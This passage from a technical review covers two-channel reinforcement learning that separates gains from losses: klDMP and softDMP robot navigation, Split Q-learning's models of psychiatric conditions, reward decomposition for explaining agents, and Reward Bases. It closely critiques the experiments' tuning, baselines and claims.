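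Soft Q-learning did best with η = 0, where each backup is a plain average over the next actions. This scalar learner avoided collisions very well in the T-maze and the three-room maze. Averaging lowers the value of positions near a wall, much as SARSA lowers the value of positions near the cliff.

The two-channel learners also had an advantage unrelated to separating gains from losses, because their gain channels used a discount factor of 0.99, whereas DQN and soft Q-learning used 0.9. With a goal 50 steps away, the reward of 5 is discounted to about 0.03 for the scalar learners and 3.1 for the gain channels. Far from the goal, the reward therefore gives a scalar learner little basis for choosing a direction. Wang and Uchibe also reported that the methods' relative performance was sensitive to these settings.

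They showed results for the best η in each maze. For softDMP with two buffers, it was 1000 in the U-maze and the three-room maze and 100 in the T-maze. With five actions, the soft maximum is at most log(5)/η below the true maximum, or 0.0016 at η = 1000. The best versions therefore used backups almost as hard as Deep MaxPain's, although small differences can add up over a long route.

### klDMP: each policy as the other's prior

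In softDMP, the gain channel learns nothing from the loss channel. The two meet only when the robot chooses a movement, so a gain value can still promise a reward that the robot could collect only by driving into a wall. KlDMP makes the channels interact during learning. In softDMP, the default policy of soft Q-learning, or prior, gives every action the same probability. In klDMP, the pain-avoiding policy is the prior for the gain channel, and the goal-seeking policy is the prior for the loss channel:

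goal(a|s) ∝ avoid(a|s) exp(η Q+(s, a))

avoid(a|s) ∝ goal(a|s) exp(η Q-(s, a))

The learner recomputes both policies after each value update and uses them in the next backups. The targets are

gain target = r+ + (γ/η) log Σ avoid(a'|s') exp(η Q+(s', a'))

loss target = r- - (γ/η) log Σ goal(a'|s') exp(-η Q-(s', a'))

where each sum runs over the actions a' available in the next state s'. (Each channel can have its own γ and η.) In the gain target, r+ is the gain the robot has just received. The exponential is large for actions that promise large gains, and the factor avoid(a'|s') shrinks the contribution of any action that the pain-avoiding policy would rarely take. The logarithm and the division by η turn the sum back into a value.

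In the loss target, the minus signs turn the soft maximum into a soft minimum, so the most harmful action dominates. The factor goal(a'|s') reduces the contribution of harmful actions that the goal-seeking policy would rarely take.

Substituting one of the coupled policy formulas into the other shows that each round of updates multiplies an action's probability by exp(η(Q+ + Q-)) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the values stay fixed, both policies end up choosing the action with the highest Q+ + Q-. In the linked room of the two-room example, that action is leaving, so entering the room has a gain value of 0 and a loss value of 0. In the unlinked room, it is the action that brings the reward, so entering has a gain value of 10 and a loss value of 0. The sums, 0 and 10, are the true values of the two rooms, which MaxPain cannot tell apart.

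But a loss channel that considers only the actions the robot prefers no longer learns the worst case. Wang and Uchibe saw this problem in a 9 × 9 grid maze with +1 for reaching the goal and -0.1 for each collision. Early in learning, the values are poor and the policies quickly become overconfident. With η = 1000, the policies narrowed so fast that punishment hardly spread through the loss values, and the agent took shortcuts without doing enough to avoid the walls.

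Their remedy is to mix each prior with a uniform policy:

softened prior = ε/n + (1 - ε) × prior

where n is the number of actions. With ε = 0 the channels are fully coupled, and with ε = 1 the prior is uniform, as in softDMP. A value of 0.3 restored the spread of punishment and led to safer routes. Across five runs at several values of η, settings between 0.3 and 0.6 shortened the routes faster while keeping collisions low, and softening helped most when η was small.

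Wang and Uchibe also compared agents with no experience buffer, one buffer and two buffers in a larger three-room grid of 36 by 19 cells. Using a buffer made learning more stable than updating after each step. At small η, agents with no buffer or one buffer often reverted to risky shortcuts, while those with two still learned to avoid the walls. The gain values looked much the same with one buffer or two, but the loss values showed the dangerous areas much more clearly with two.

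### Steadier, but not faster

The 2026 robot experiments used the same three kinds of maze and the same rewards, +5 and -0.5, with five runs of each method. Wang and Uchibe set η = 1000 and ε = 0.6 for klDMP.

| Method | Trajectory length | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | longest | highest, especially in the three-room maze |
| Soft Q-learning | long, because it steers cautiously | much lower than DQN |
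| softDMP | short | falls quickly early on, but varies more in the three-room maze |
| klDMP | competitive | steadier than softDMP |

KlDMP learned slightly more slowly than softDMP at the start. Wang and Uchibe conclude that the main benefit of coupling is more stable coordination between the channels, not faster learning. They suggest, as a possible explanation, that the interaction stabilises the values as the two policies become more informative.

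The settings that did best on the robot make this explanation unlikely, because they make klDMP's backups almost the same as Deep MaxPain's. With ε = 0.6 and five actions, as in the 2024 experiments, every action's softened prior is at least 0.12. The coupled gain target can therefore be at most log(1/0.12)/1000, or about 0.002, below the target with a true maximum. The same limit applies to the gap between the coupled loss target and the one with a true minimum. Over a long route, these differences could total about 0.2 in the gain channel if its discount factor was still 0.99, which is small compared with the goal's reward of 5. At η = 10, the limit per backup would be 0.2, and the coupling could matter much more.

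The tuning was also uneven, because Wang and Uchibe searched for klDMP's best η and ε in the new experiments but took the other methods' settings from the 2024 study. They gave softDMP η = 10,000 and described it as the best setting from that study, although the 2024 paper lists 1000, 100 and 1000 for softDMP with two buffers. KlDMP also had extra network outputs for its two policies. Its steadier collision rate could come from the coupling, the extra outputs or the new tuning. Five runs per method are also few for comparing how much results vary.

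Neither study tested the simplest alternative to a separate loss channel, a scalar learner with a larger collision penalty. With a penalty of -2 instead of -0.5, for example, DQN or soft Q-learning might have taken somewhat longer routes and collided less often. Wang and Uchibe also did not run a constrained learner as a baseline, and their TurtleBot3 was only simulated, whereas Okada's robot was physical. They leave continuous movements and automatic ways of setting η and ε to future work.

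### A pushing robot with continuous actions

All of these algorithms choose from a short list of movements, but a robot arm has to choose forces or speeds from a continuous range. Taisuke Kobayashi, Takumi Aotani and colleagues had already built RP-AC, a reward-punishment learner for this case, in 2019. *報酬と罰を考慮した安全な強化学習* ("Safe reinforcement learning that considers reward and punishment"; Aotani [青谷], 2019) describes it as an actor-critic method. Here the actor is a policy that outputs continuous commands, and the learner adjusts it along a gradient, the direction that raises its expected return.

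Kobayashi and colleagues put the immediate reward and punishment into the gradient along with the channels' value estimates, so the balance between the channels changes with what is happening to the robot instead of staying at a fixed ratio. They compared RP-AC with an ordinary actor-critic learner on a task where the robot had to push an object. The ordinary learner emphasized safety so much that it never learned the task, whereas RP-AC learned it and was equally safe.

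The scalar baseline took too few risks here, whereas the scalar DQN baseline took too many in the mazes. The size of the penalty could explain either fault. A smaller penalty might have let the baseline push the object, perhaps less safely. A fair comparison would try several penalties and plot success against harm.

### One critic or two on a humanoid

Researchers working on walking robots also use separate critics, but they usually divide the reward by task, such as walking and reaching, rather than into gains and losses. Yardımcı (2026), in *Critic Architecture Matters*, compared using one critic with using two on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that had to reach for targets with its right arm while standing or walking. One learner had a single critic for the combined reward, and the other had one critic for walking and balance and another for reaching. Both had separate actors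 for the legs and the arm.

In the original test, the standing robot with two critics reached targets 3.5 times faster than the one with a single critic. But the test held the robots' fingers open, and the single-critic robot had controlled its own fingers for 18,838 of its 20,000 training iterations. Yardımcı retested the same trained single-critic policy with finger control restored and changed nothing else.

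| | One critic, fingers held open | One critic, own finger control | Two critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing: successful reaches | 53.8% | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Standing: steps per reach | 22.6 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Standing: successes per 1,000 steps | 7.0 | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| Walking: successful reaches | 51.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Walking: steps per reach | 16.4 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Walking: successes per 1,000 steps | 7.7 | 13.3 | 13.7 |

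The lead in speed while standing fell from 3.5 times to 1.3 times, and the lead in successes per 1,000 steps while walking almost disappeared. The remaining gap may not come from the critics either, because the two learners had different training schedules and reward weights. The one-critic learner ended its training standing still, while the two-critic learner ended it walking at up to 0.6 metres per second. Yardımcı trained each design only once, without fixing a random seed, and tested both arms with the leg controller from the two-critic design.

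The learners also differed in credit assignment, which is how a learner attributes an outcome to particular actions. A critic supplies an advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. Suppose on one step the legs stumble, with an advantage of -2, while the arm makes a good movement, with an advantage of +1. The two-critic learner sends -2 to the legs and +1 to the arm. The one-critic learner sends the total, -1, to both actors, so it discourages the arm's good movement.

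But a learner with two critics could also add their advantages and send the total to both actors, combining the architecture of the two-critic design with the credit assignment of the one-critic design. Without testing this third learner, or something like it, researchers can't tell whether an improvement comes from estimating the values separately or from giving each actor its own signal.

Deep MaxPain does not have this problem, because it has no separate actors for different body parts. But it combines separate estimates with worst-case backups, different discount factors and a policy mixture, and any of these could make a robot safer. Testing the separation alone would require giving a scalar learner the same horizon and a choice of penalties, then adding one change at a time.

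Yardımcı specifies such a test for the humanoid. The two learners would differ only in the critic, with the same training schedule, actions, rewards and update rule, and the test would use at least three random seeds. He has prepared the code but has not yet run the experiment. Other teams have compared several critics with one as part of larger projects. In CWI, a 2026 system for walking and handling objects, replacing three critics with one made the simulated robot's hand follow its target less accurately.

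## Split Q-learning and its models of psychiatric conditions

MaxPain uses a best-case backup for gains and a worst-case backup for losses, while Split Q-learning uses a best-case backup for both. Baihan Lin of Columbia University and colleagues at IBM Research introduced Split Q-learning in 2019. They wanted one family of agents that could imitate how people with various psychiatric and neurological conditions learn from gains and losses, so they gave each channel two extra settings. A memory factor λ sets how much of the old value carries over at each update, and a reward weight w multiplies each new gain or loss.

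### The algorithm and its two versions

The agent keeps a table of gain values and a table of loss values. It takes the action with the highest Q+ + Q-, or a random action 5% of the time, and then updates both entries for that action:

Q+(s, a) ← λ+ Q+(s, a) + α[w+ r+ + γ max Q+(s', a') - Q+(s, a)]

Q-(s, a) ← λ- Q-(s, a) + α[w- r- + γ max Q-(s', a') - Q-(s, a)]

With all four settings at 1, which Lin's group calls the standard version, each line is the ordinary Q-learning update.

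Lin and colleagues use these rules in *A Story of Two Streams*. *Split Q Learning* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2019), a two-page paper from the same year, leaves the weights out of the updates and applies them when the agent chooses an action, using the sum w+ Q+ + w- Q-. In the paper's text, the parameters φ1 and φ2 are the memory factors and φ3 and φ4 are the weights, but in its algorithm and table, φ1 and φ3 are the memory factors and φ2 and φ4 are the weights. With the algorithm's ordering, the table matches the one in *A Story of Two Streams*.

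The two versions make the same choices as long as both tables start at zero and the weights stay fixed during learning. If w+ is 0.5 and an action brings a gain of 10, the first version learns from a gain of 5, while the second learns from the full 10 and halves the stored value when it chooses. Halving every gain halves every gain value, because the largest of several halved numbers is half the largest number.

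### Memory and reward weight

Suppose that γ is 0, so the future does not count, and that an action brings the same gain r every time. Its value stops changing when it reaches

Q+ = α w r / (1 - λ + α)

With α = 0.1, w = 1 and r = 1, the value settles at 1 if the memory factor is 1, and at about 0.17 if the memory factor is 0.5. An agent with a memory factor of 1 and a reward weight of 0.17 also settles at 0.17. These last two agents differ only in how fast they reach that value. After three rewards, the agent with a memory factor of 0.5 has a value of 0.16, and the other has a value of 0.05.

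Even this difference disappears if the learning rate can vary too. Collecting the terms of the update shows that a channel with memory factor λ behaves exactly like an ordinary Q-learning channel with these settings:

- learning rate: 1 - λ + α
- reward weight: α w / (1 - λ + α)
- discount factor: α γ / (1 - λ + α)

For α = 0.1, λ = 0.5, w = 1 and γ = 0.95, the equivalent learning rate, reward weight and discount factor are 0.6, 0.17 and 0.16. The forgetful agent therefore learns fast, gives rewards little weight and heavily discounts future ones. In a one-step task, choices alone cannot distinguish a poor memory from a faster learning rate combined with a weaker response to reward. The memory factor also has little to do with the passage of time, since an action's value fades only when the agent takes that action again.

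In the published experiments, the learning rate was 1/n^0.8, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. The learning rate approaches zero as n grows, and so does the value of any channel with a memory factor below 1. With a memory factor of 0.5, an action that always brings a gain of 1 has a value of about 0.15 after 20 tries and 0.05 after 100.

Early updates can make the gain value negative even if the agent has never suffered a loss. Each update multiplies the old value by λ - α, and α is 0.57 on the second try. If an agent with λ = 0.1 gains 10 on its first try and nothing on its second, its gain value goes from 10 to -4.7.

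### Settings for six conditions

Bouneffouf, Rish and Cecchi chose the settings for an earlier paper on simpler choice problems, *Bandit Models of Human Behavior* (2017). They picked the values by hand after reading the clinical literature and did not fit them to patients. Each value varies from agent to agent, by ±0.1 in most cases and ±10 for the weights of 100.

| Agent | λ+ | w+ | λ- | w- | Clinical idea |
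|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | strong past associations do not fade |
| ADHD | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | associations are stored poorly |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | apathy and memory loss |
| Chronic pain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | weaker response to reward |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | overeating as an exaggerated reward |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | better learning from bad outcomes |
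| "Moderate" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | stand-in for normal learning |
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

The Parkinson's setting refers to the unmedicated patients studied by Frank and colleagues. Frontotemporal dementia here means the behavioural variant, which changes personality and often eating habits. Two more agents use only one channel each. The positive-only agent has λ- and w- at 0, and the negative-only agent has λ+ and w+ at 0.

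Bouneffouf and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming to model the disorders accurately, and that the parameters would have to be learned from patient data. *Split Q Learning* proposed doing this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a person's choices. The only human data in *A Story of Two Streams* come from healthy volunteers, whose choices over 95 draws of a card game are plotted beside those of the agents.

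### A task in which the split should make no difference

In the first experiment in *A Story of Two Streams*, the agent chooses left or right, passes through a state with no reward, and reaches a state that gives a random reward. Each reward distribution mixes two bell curves, for example one centred on 10 with a probability of 0.3 and one centred on -5 with a probability of 0.7. Lin and colleagues generated 100 such scenarios, ran every agent 100 times in each, and counted the scenarios in which each agent beat each of the others. The agents included MaxPain and three baselines, which were Q-learning, SARSA and double Q-learning, which keeps two value tables to reduce overestimates.

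| Agent | Average share of wins |
|---|---|
| MaxPain | 55.7% |
| Q-learning | 55.1% |
| SARSA | 53.4% |
| Split Q-learning, weights at choice | 48.0% |
| Double Q-learning | 45.2% |
| Split Q-learning, weights in update | 40.5% |
| Positive-only | 37.8% |
| Negative-only | 17.9% |

In direct comparisons, Q-learning and SARSA each beat standard Split Q-learning in 63 scenarios and lost in 37. The agents named after disorders won between 10% (addiction) and 33% (ADHD) of their comparisons with Q-learning, SARSA, double Q-learning and standard Split Q-learning. Yet the paper's abstract states that Split Q-learning and its clinical variants "consistently outperform" Q-learning and SARSA.

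The published equations cannot explain the size of these differences. After going left or right, the agent has only one action in each state, so every maximum runs over a single number. Both channels therefore evaluate the same behaviour, and Q+ + Q- equals the ordinary Q-value after every update. Q-learning, SARSA and both versions of standard Split Q-learning should then perform equally well, apart from luck. If two agents are equally good, the number of wins out of 100 has a standard deviation of 5. The 58 to 42 result between the two split versions could easily be luck, but 63 to 37 would be unusual. MaxPain's 74 to 26 win over standard Split Q-learning would be very unusual if MaxPain's two weights were equal. Details of the code that the equations leave out probably contributed.

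The one-channel agents lose information, but which of them does worse depends on the task. In 2020, Lin's group removed the intermediate state and widened the bell curves. The negative-only agent then won 31.8% of its contests and the positive-only agent won 22.4%, reversing their earlier order.

### The gambling task

Lin and colleagues report running each agent 200 times over 500 draws on the Iowa Gambling Task, where the split agents receive each card's win and loss separately. In the first payoff scheme, the chronic-pain agent scored highest with 1,146 points, followed by the Parkinson's agent with 1,124. In the second, the Parkinson's agent scored 1,129 and the chronic-pain agent 1,128.

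A player who drew only from the good decks would average 12,500 points over 500 draws and 1,250 over 50, so the scores may cover fewer draws than stated. Even over 50 draws, always picking deck D, which loses 250 on one card in ten, would give a standard error of about 38 points across 200 runs, which is larger than the gaps between the leading agents.

The settings explain the agents' choices better than the clinical labels do. The table shows the average total value of each pair of decks after an agent has drawn 100 cards from every deck, if each draw counts as a one-step task.

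| Agent | Bad decks (win 100, lose 125 on average) | Good decks (win 50, lose 25 on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | -25 | +25 |
| Addiction | +94 | +49 |
| Chronic pain | -123 | -24 |

The addiction agent's loss channel has faded to about 5% of its proper size, so the agent favors larger wins. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, it learned quickly at first and was ahead of Q-learning at around 20 draws, but over the long run it stayed with the decks that had larger wins and larger losses. The chronic-pain agent has almost no gain values left and simply avoids losses. It scores well because the decks with small losses happen to be the good ones. Lin and colleagues consider its high score consistent with what clinicians know about chronic pain, but their literature review cites a study by Hess and colleagues in which chronic-pain patients drew more cards from the bad decks than healthy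 people did.

### Pac-Man

Pac-Man has many steps and many choices, so here the separate maxima matter. Eating a dot gave 10 points, clearing the maze 500 and eating a frightened ghost 200. Each step cost 1 point and being caught cost 500. Besides the normal game, Lin and colleagues created three versions in which the rules could change every ten rounds. In each, the gains had a 50% chance of being altered, and so, independently, did the losses:

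- muting set the rewards in that stream to zero
- scaling multiplied them by 100
- flipping reversed their sign, turning gains into losses or losses into gains

Over 1,000 episodes, Split Q-learning had higher average final scores than Q-learning and double Q-learning in all four conditions, while MaxPain did poorly. *Split Q Learning* had reported more modest preliminary results on nine computer games, where the split agents beat Q-learning in the long run "in certain conditions".

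The standard version sets all four parameters to 1, so extra parameters cannot explain its lead. Its updates differ from those of Q-learning only in that each channel picks its own best next action. Split Q-learning therefore has the full additivity problem, and would enter the linked room in the two-room example. In Pac-Man, its loss values are computed as if the agent will always dodge the ghosts, and its gain values as if it will always go for the dots. This optimism may have helped the agent keep collecting dots, but Lin and colleagues did not test that explanation. They could have tested it with an agent whose two tables both back up their values for the action with the highest total.

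The disorder agents also differ from Q-learning in their memory and weights. When the signs flipped, several of them outperformed standard Split Q-learning, and Lin and colleagues compare the ADHD agent's success with the idea that fast-switching attention helps in some environments. A simpler explanation is the learning rate. Q-learning's rate kept falling, so it adapted more and more slowly when the rules changed. The ADHD agent's memory factor of 0.2 is equivalent to a learning rate that never drops below 0.8. A plain Q-learner with a high, constant learning rate might have adapted as well, but the experiments did not include that control.

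The chronic-pain agent hid in a corner far from the ghosts and left nearby dots uneaten, and it scored very low as a result. Hiding is a reasonable choice under its settings. With a discount factor of 0.95, losing 1 point per step forever amounts to a discounted loss of 20 points, compared with 500 for being caught. In a situation the agent has met 100 times, a dot adds only about 0.24 to its gain value.

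### Bandits

A bandit problem has no later steps and so no additivity problem. Bouneffouf and colleagues started from Thompson sampling, an algorithm for options that either succeed or fail. It counts the successes S and failures F of each option, draws a random number from a distribution centred on S/(S + F), and picks the option with the highest number. Options with few trials have wide distributions, so the agent still tries them sometimes. Their version adds the four settings:

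after a success: S ← λ+ S + w+

after a failure: F ← λ- F + w-

Thompson sampling already tracks gains and losses separately, so any improvement here must come from the additional parameters. With a memory factor of 0.5 and a weight of 1, S never exceeds 2, no matter how many successes occur in a row, and the agent remains uncertain about every option.

In tests on four classification data sets, the agents guessed each item's class without seeing its features and got a reward of 1 for each correct guess. The table gives the average error rates when the agents learned only from successes, only from failures, or from both.

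| Learning from | Thompson sampling | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 55.6% | Addiction, 51.5% | Frontotemporal dementia, 59.2% |
| Failures | 61.2% | Moderate, 52.7% | Addiction, 62.8% |
| Both | 57.0% | Frontotemporal dementia, 49.6% | Parkinson's, 58.0% |

The best of seven variants will often beat a single baseline by chance. But the ADHD, Alzheimer's, chronic-pain and moderate agents, which all forget successes, beat Thompson sampling in all three rows. Forgetting seems to have helped on these data, which Bouneffouf and colleagues describe as non-stationary.

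*Unified Models of Human Behavioral Agents in Bandits, Contextual Bandits and RL* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2020) extended the split to contextual bandits, where the agent sees some information about the situation before it chooses. The agent learns one linear prediction of gains and another of losses, and adds the two. In 80 scored scenarios of a two-option task, it lost 49 to 31 to the same algorithm without the split, and 71 to 9 to LinUCB, a standard method that adds a bonus for uncertainty. But the split bandit agent beat Thompson sampling 48 to 32. On the gambling task, the split contextual agent scored highest in the first scheme (1,201, compared with 1,165 for LinUCB and 1,086 for Q-learning). In the second scheme, an agent that usually picks the deck with the best average so far and sometimes a random one scored highest, with 1,198. *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma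 to Mimic Human Behavior* (2020) reuses the split agents and their disorder settings in a game between two players.

### Studies of patients

Researchers have since fitted models with separate gain and loss parameters to patients' choices. The studies below did not use Split Q-learning itself, but their results can be compared with its hand-chosen settings.

*Differences in Learning and Persistency Characterizing Behavior in Chronic Pain* compared people with chronic pain and healthy people on the Iowa Gambling Task. The patients had higher learning rates for both rewards and punishments, and the difference between the two rates suggested that rewards drove their choices more. They drew more cards from deck B, which has large wins and a rare, very large loss, whereas the chronic-pain agent would avoid that deck. Elvemo and colleagues had found that people with chronic pain reported lower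 responsiveness to reward, which fits the agent's low reward weight better.

The addiction model agrees only partly with patient data. *Impaired Learning From Negative Feedback in Stimulant Use Disorder* found that patients learned more slowly from punishment than other people and were less sensitive to outcomes in general, while their reward learning rate did not differ significantly. The addiction agent also responds too weakly to losses, but its memory factor of 0.5 amounts to a fast learning rate for losses combined with a low weight, whereas the patients learned slowly from punishment.

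Whether a condition changes sensitivity or learning speed also matters to clinicians. In a 2013 analysis of depression, Huys and colleagues attributed poorer reward learning to lower reward sensitivity rather than the learning rate, according to *HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (2024). The best model in *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* has a separate learning rate, sensitivity and shift for rewards and for losses. The sensitivity scales outcomes up or down, and the shift makes all outcomes seem better or worse. The researchers could estimate these parameters independently, and the estimates stayed stable over time in people without depression. Adding a memory factor would introduce the overlap described above unless the task separated the overlapping parameters.

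A model can have separate parameters for gains and losses without storing separate values for them. The model behind the chronic-pain results, which *Alcohol intoxication and negative mood similarly affect reward learning* (2025) also uses, keeps a single expected value for each deck and applies one learning rate when the net result is zero or positive and another when it is negative. *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package* lists a one-channel gambling-task model with a decay rate for old values and a loss-aversion weight, so an agent with a single channel can also forget and overweight losses. Lin's extra table would be needed only if patients remembered gains and losses differently, and testing for that would mean fitting both models to the same patients.

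The type of task can also make a deficit look specific to one channel. *Learning to Obtain Reward, but Not Avoid Punishment* found that symptoms of post-traumatic stress in male veterans affected learning to obtain rewards but not to avoid punishments. In that task, some choices produced no feedback, which a participant could read as a missed reward or an avoided punishment. *Reward and punishment learning among people with a lifetime history of anxiety, depression, and substance use disorder* (2025) notes that most studies compare people who have one diagnosis with people who don't, so they cannot show whether a deficit is specific to that disorder or shared by many.

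Liebenow, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, recommend a different two-channel model for psychiatric conditions, Sands and Kishida's valence-partitioned reinforcement learning. It splits outcomes by sign and gives each channel its own prediction error, learning rate and discount factor, but has no memory factors or reward weights. It stores expected losses as positive numbers and subtracts them from expected gains. The published version learns state values without taking a maximum over actions, so the difference is the correct total value if the two discount factors are equal.

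The model is useful for psychiatry because it separates signals that a single value would merge. Suppose a bell comes before a gain of 10 and, a moment later, a loss of 10. Without discounting, a single-value learner ends up with a value of 0 for the bell and no prediction error when it rings. The partitioned learner stores the expected gain and the size of the expected loss in separate channels, each with a value of 10, and each channel produces an error at the bell. Researchers could look for those two errors in brain recordings even when a person's choices give no sign of them. Liebenow and colleagues consider such a model useful for conditions like addiction, in which people continue despite the harm, and they see the shortage of explicit accounts of punishment learning as a significant gap in computational psychiatry.

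## Inspecting and reweighting separate value estimates

An engineer can read an artificial agent's gain and loss values from its memory, whereas researchers would have to infer a person's from brain recordings. The engineer can also try to change the agent's priorities without retraining it, by giving one value more weight.

### Breaking a choice into its reasons

When a racing agent swerves, a single Q-value does not reveal whether the agent was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed learning one Q-value for each type of reward and explaining a choice by subtraction. If the agent prefers action a1 to action a2, the reward difference explanation is

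Δc = Qc(s, a1) - Qc(s, a2)

for each reward type c. A positive difference is a reason for the choice and a negative one is a reason against it.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between a shortcut through a crowded hall and a longer, emptier route.

| Reward type | Shortcut | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 14 | 11 | +3 |
| Time | -2 | -6 | +4 |
| Battery | -1 | -2 | +1 |
| Collisions | -6 | -1 | -5 |
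| Noise | -2 | -1 | -1 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | +2 |

With many reward types, the full list becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also defined a minimal sufficient explanation. It adds up the advantages, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds the total of the disadvantages, which is 6 here. Time alone gives 4, and time and parcels together give 7, so these two are the critical advantages.

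The other half of the explanation lists the disadvantages that make both advantages necessary. Without the smaller advantage, parcels, the robot would have only the 4 points from time. Collisions alone subtract 5 points, which outweighs those 4, so the explanation leaves out battery and noise. The full explanation is that the time saved and the extra parcels together outweigh the extra collisions, but the time saved would not have been enough by itself.

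An agent with only a gain channel and a loss channel would produce a much vaguer explanation. The gain difference would be +3 and the loss difference -1, because savings in time and battery offset most of the 5 points of extra collisions. The minimal explanation doesn't help, because it always lists both channels when they disagree. The engineer needs a separate value for each kind of harm to see which one the robot is accepting.

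### What the breakdowns revealed

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing. The rocket gets 100 points for a safe landing, loses 100 for a crash and also loses points for using fuel. It also receives shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as points for being close to the landing pad. Two of their agents learned to land safely, but the breakdowns showed that shaping rewards determined nearly all their choices, which a designer could not have learned from the landings alone. Even near the pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the critical reasons were speed and distance.

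The breakdowns also exposed a numerical error in one agent, which had huge positive values for penalties that could only be negative. The researchers traced this to the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. It produced small positive values early in training, which grew because the agent used its own estimates as targets. The same check works for a two-channel agent, since a loss value above zero or a gain value below zero must be wrong. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the idea to actor-critic learners, where separate estimates help designers find out why training failed.

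These examples involve experts who know the reward function. A 2019 user study by Anderson and colleagues, cited in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), compared several kinds of explanation for other people and found that reward decomposition contributed to their understanding of an agent. *Integrating Policy Summaries* itself combined reward decomposition with summaries of how the agent behaves in selected situations, and found significant benefits for both. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says such explanations may help laypeople understand how an agent's objectives influence its decisions, but considers further steps necessary before anyone can act on them.

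Later work has mostly combined reward decomposition with other methods, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning: Targets, Methods and Needs* (2025). The separate value estimates don't show when a reward or harm is expected, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a loss value of -5.9 could mean a harm of 5.9 now or a harm of 10 in five steps. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) instead breaks the prediction down by time step, so that a person can compare what two actions are expected to bring and when. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey of methods for wireless networks, still presents reward decomposition much as Juozapaitis and colleagues described it.

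### When a breakdown misleads

A component value predicts reward under a particular policy, so the breakdown is accurate only if the agent follows that policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues showed this on a grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, using an agent that learned a separate best-case value for each reward type. The agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its gold value was based on fetching gold next, while its treasure value was based on taking the treasure next. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one step reduced the treasure's value by only 0.15, so adding the gold value made waiting look better every time. The breakdown let the researchers find the fault, but its forecast was wrong because the agent never collected the gold.

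They recommend the shared-action rule that Laroche and colleagues also studied, in which every component uses the action with the largest total value. They gave the first proof that, when the values are stored in tables, each component converges to its correct value under the best policy. SARSA's component values include the effects of exploration, so they can mislead once the agent stops exploring. On the grid, however, both rules produced values very close to the correct ones.

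MaxPain's loss values describe the pain-seeking policy, so they are not forecasts either. In the corridor with the staircase, an engineer who read the first step's loss value of -7.29 as a forecast would conclude that the robot was likely to fall. The value does explain why the robot turned back, because the score included it. An engineer who also wants a forecast could train a third value on the behaviour the robot actually follows.

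A reward difference explanation, which subtracts one action's values from another's, explains an agent's choice only if the agent chose by adding its channels' values. In the Deep MaxPain example, going sideways scores 7 points higher than going forward by this method, but the robot goes forward more than twice as often because it mixes the channels' policies instead.

In a neural network, the channels may also share their early layers (the encoder), as Juozapaitis and colleagues allow. Training one channel can then change the other's estimate. Suppose both channels read one shared feature h, with Q+ = 2h and Q- = -3h. After a collision, training raises h from 1 to 1.2 so that Q- falls from -3 to -3.6. Q+ then rises from 2 to 2.4, although the agent has learned nothing new about gains. A large enough network can keep such effects small, but separate tables or networks rule them out.

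Putting the breakdown into words doesn't remove these problems. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) gave a large language model access to the explanation data of trained robot controllers. A sentence based on a false component value would still be false, and it would be harder to check than the number.

### Reward Bases: changing the weights

Animals seem able to change their priorities without relearning. In one experiment, rats learned that one lever signalled sugar solution and another signalled unpleasantly salty water. The experimenters then gave them drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state the rats had never experienced, and the rats immediately approached the salt lever. A learner that stored only one value per lever would have to taste the salt in its new state before the salt lever's value changed.

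Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, a model they had first released as a preprint in 2023, explain this with one value table per type of reward. Each table i learns from its own reward ri and its own prediction error:

δi = ri + γ Vi(s') - Vi(s)

The animal then adds the tables, each multiplied by its current need mi:

V(s) = Σ mi Vi(s)

The needs enter at the moment of choice, so a change in hunger or thirst changes every value at once.

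Suppose an animal can feed in a thicket full of thorns or in an open meadow. The weight on every need starts at 1. The animal then injures its leg, and the weight on harm doubles.

| Place | Food | Water | Harm | Total before injury | Total after injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thicket | 10 | 0 | -4 | 6 | 2 |
| Meadow | 4 | 1 | -1 | 4 | 3 |

The animal switches to the meadow on its next trip. A learner that keeps a single value for each place has stored only 6 for the thicket and 4 for the meadow. If its learning rate is 0.1 and each trip to the thicket now brings a net reward of 2, it needs seven more trips through the thorns before its estimate for the thicket falls below 4.

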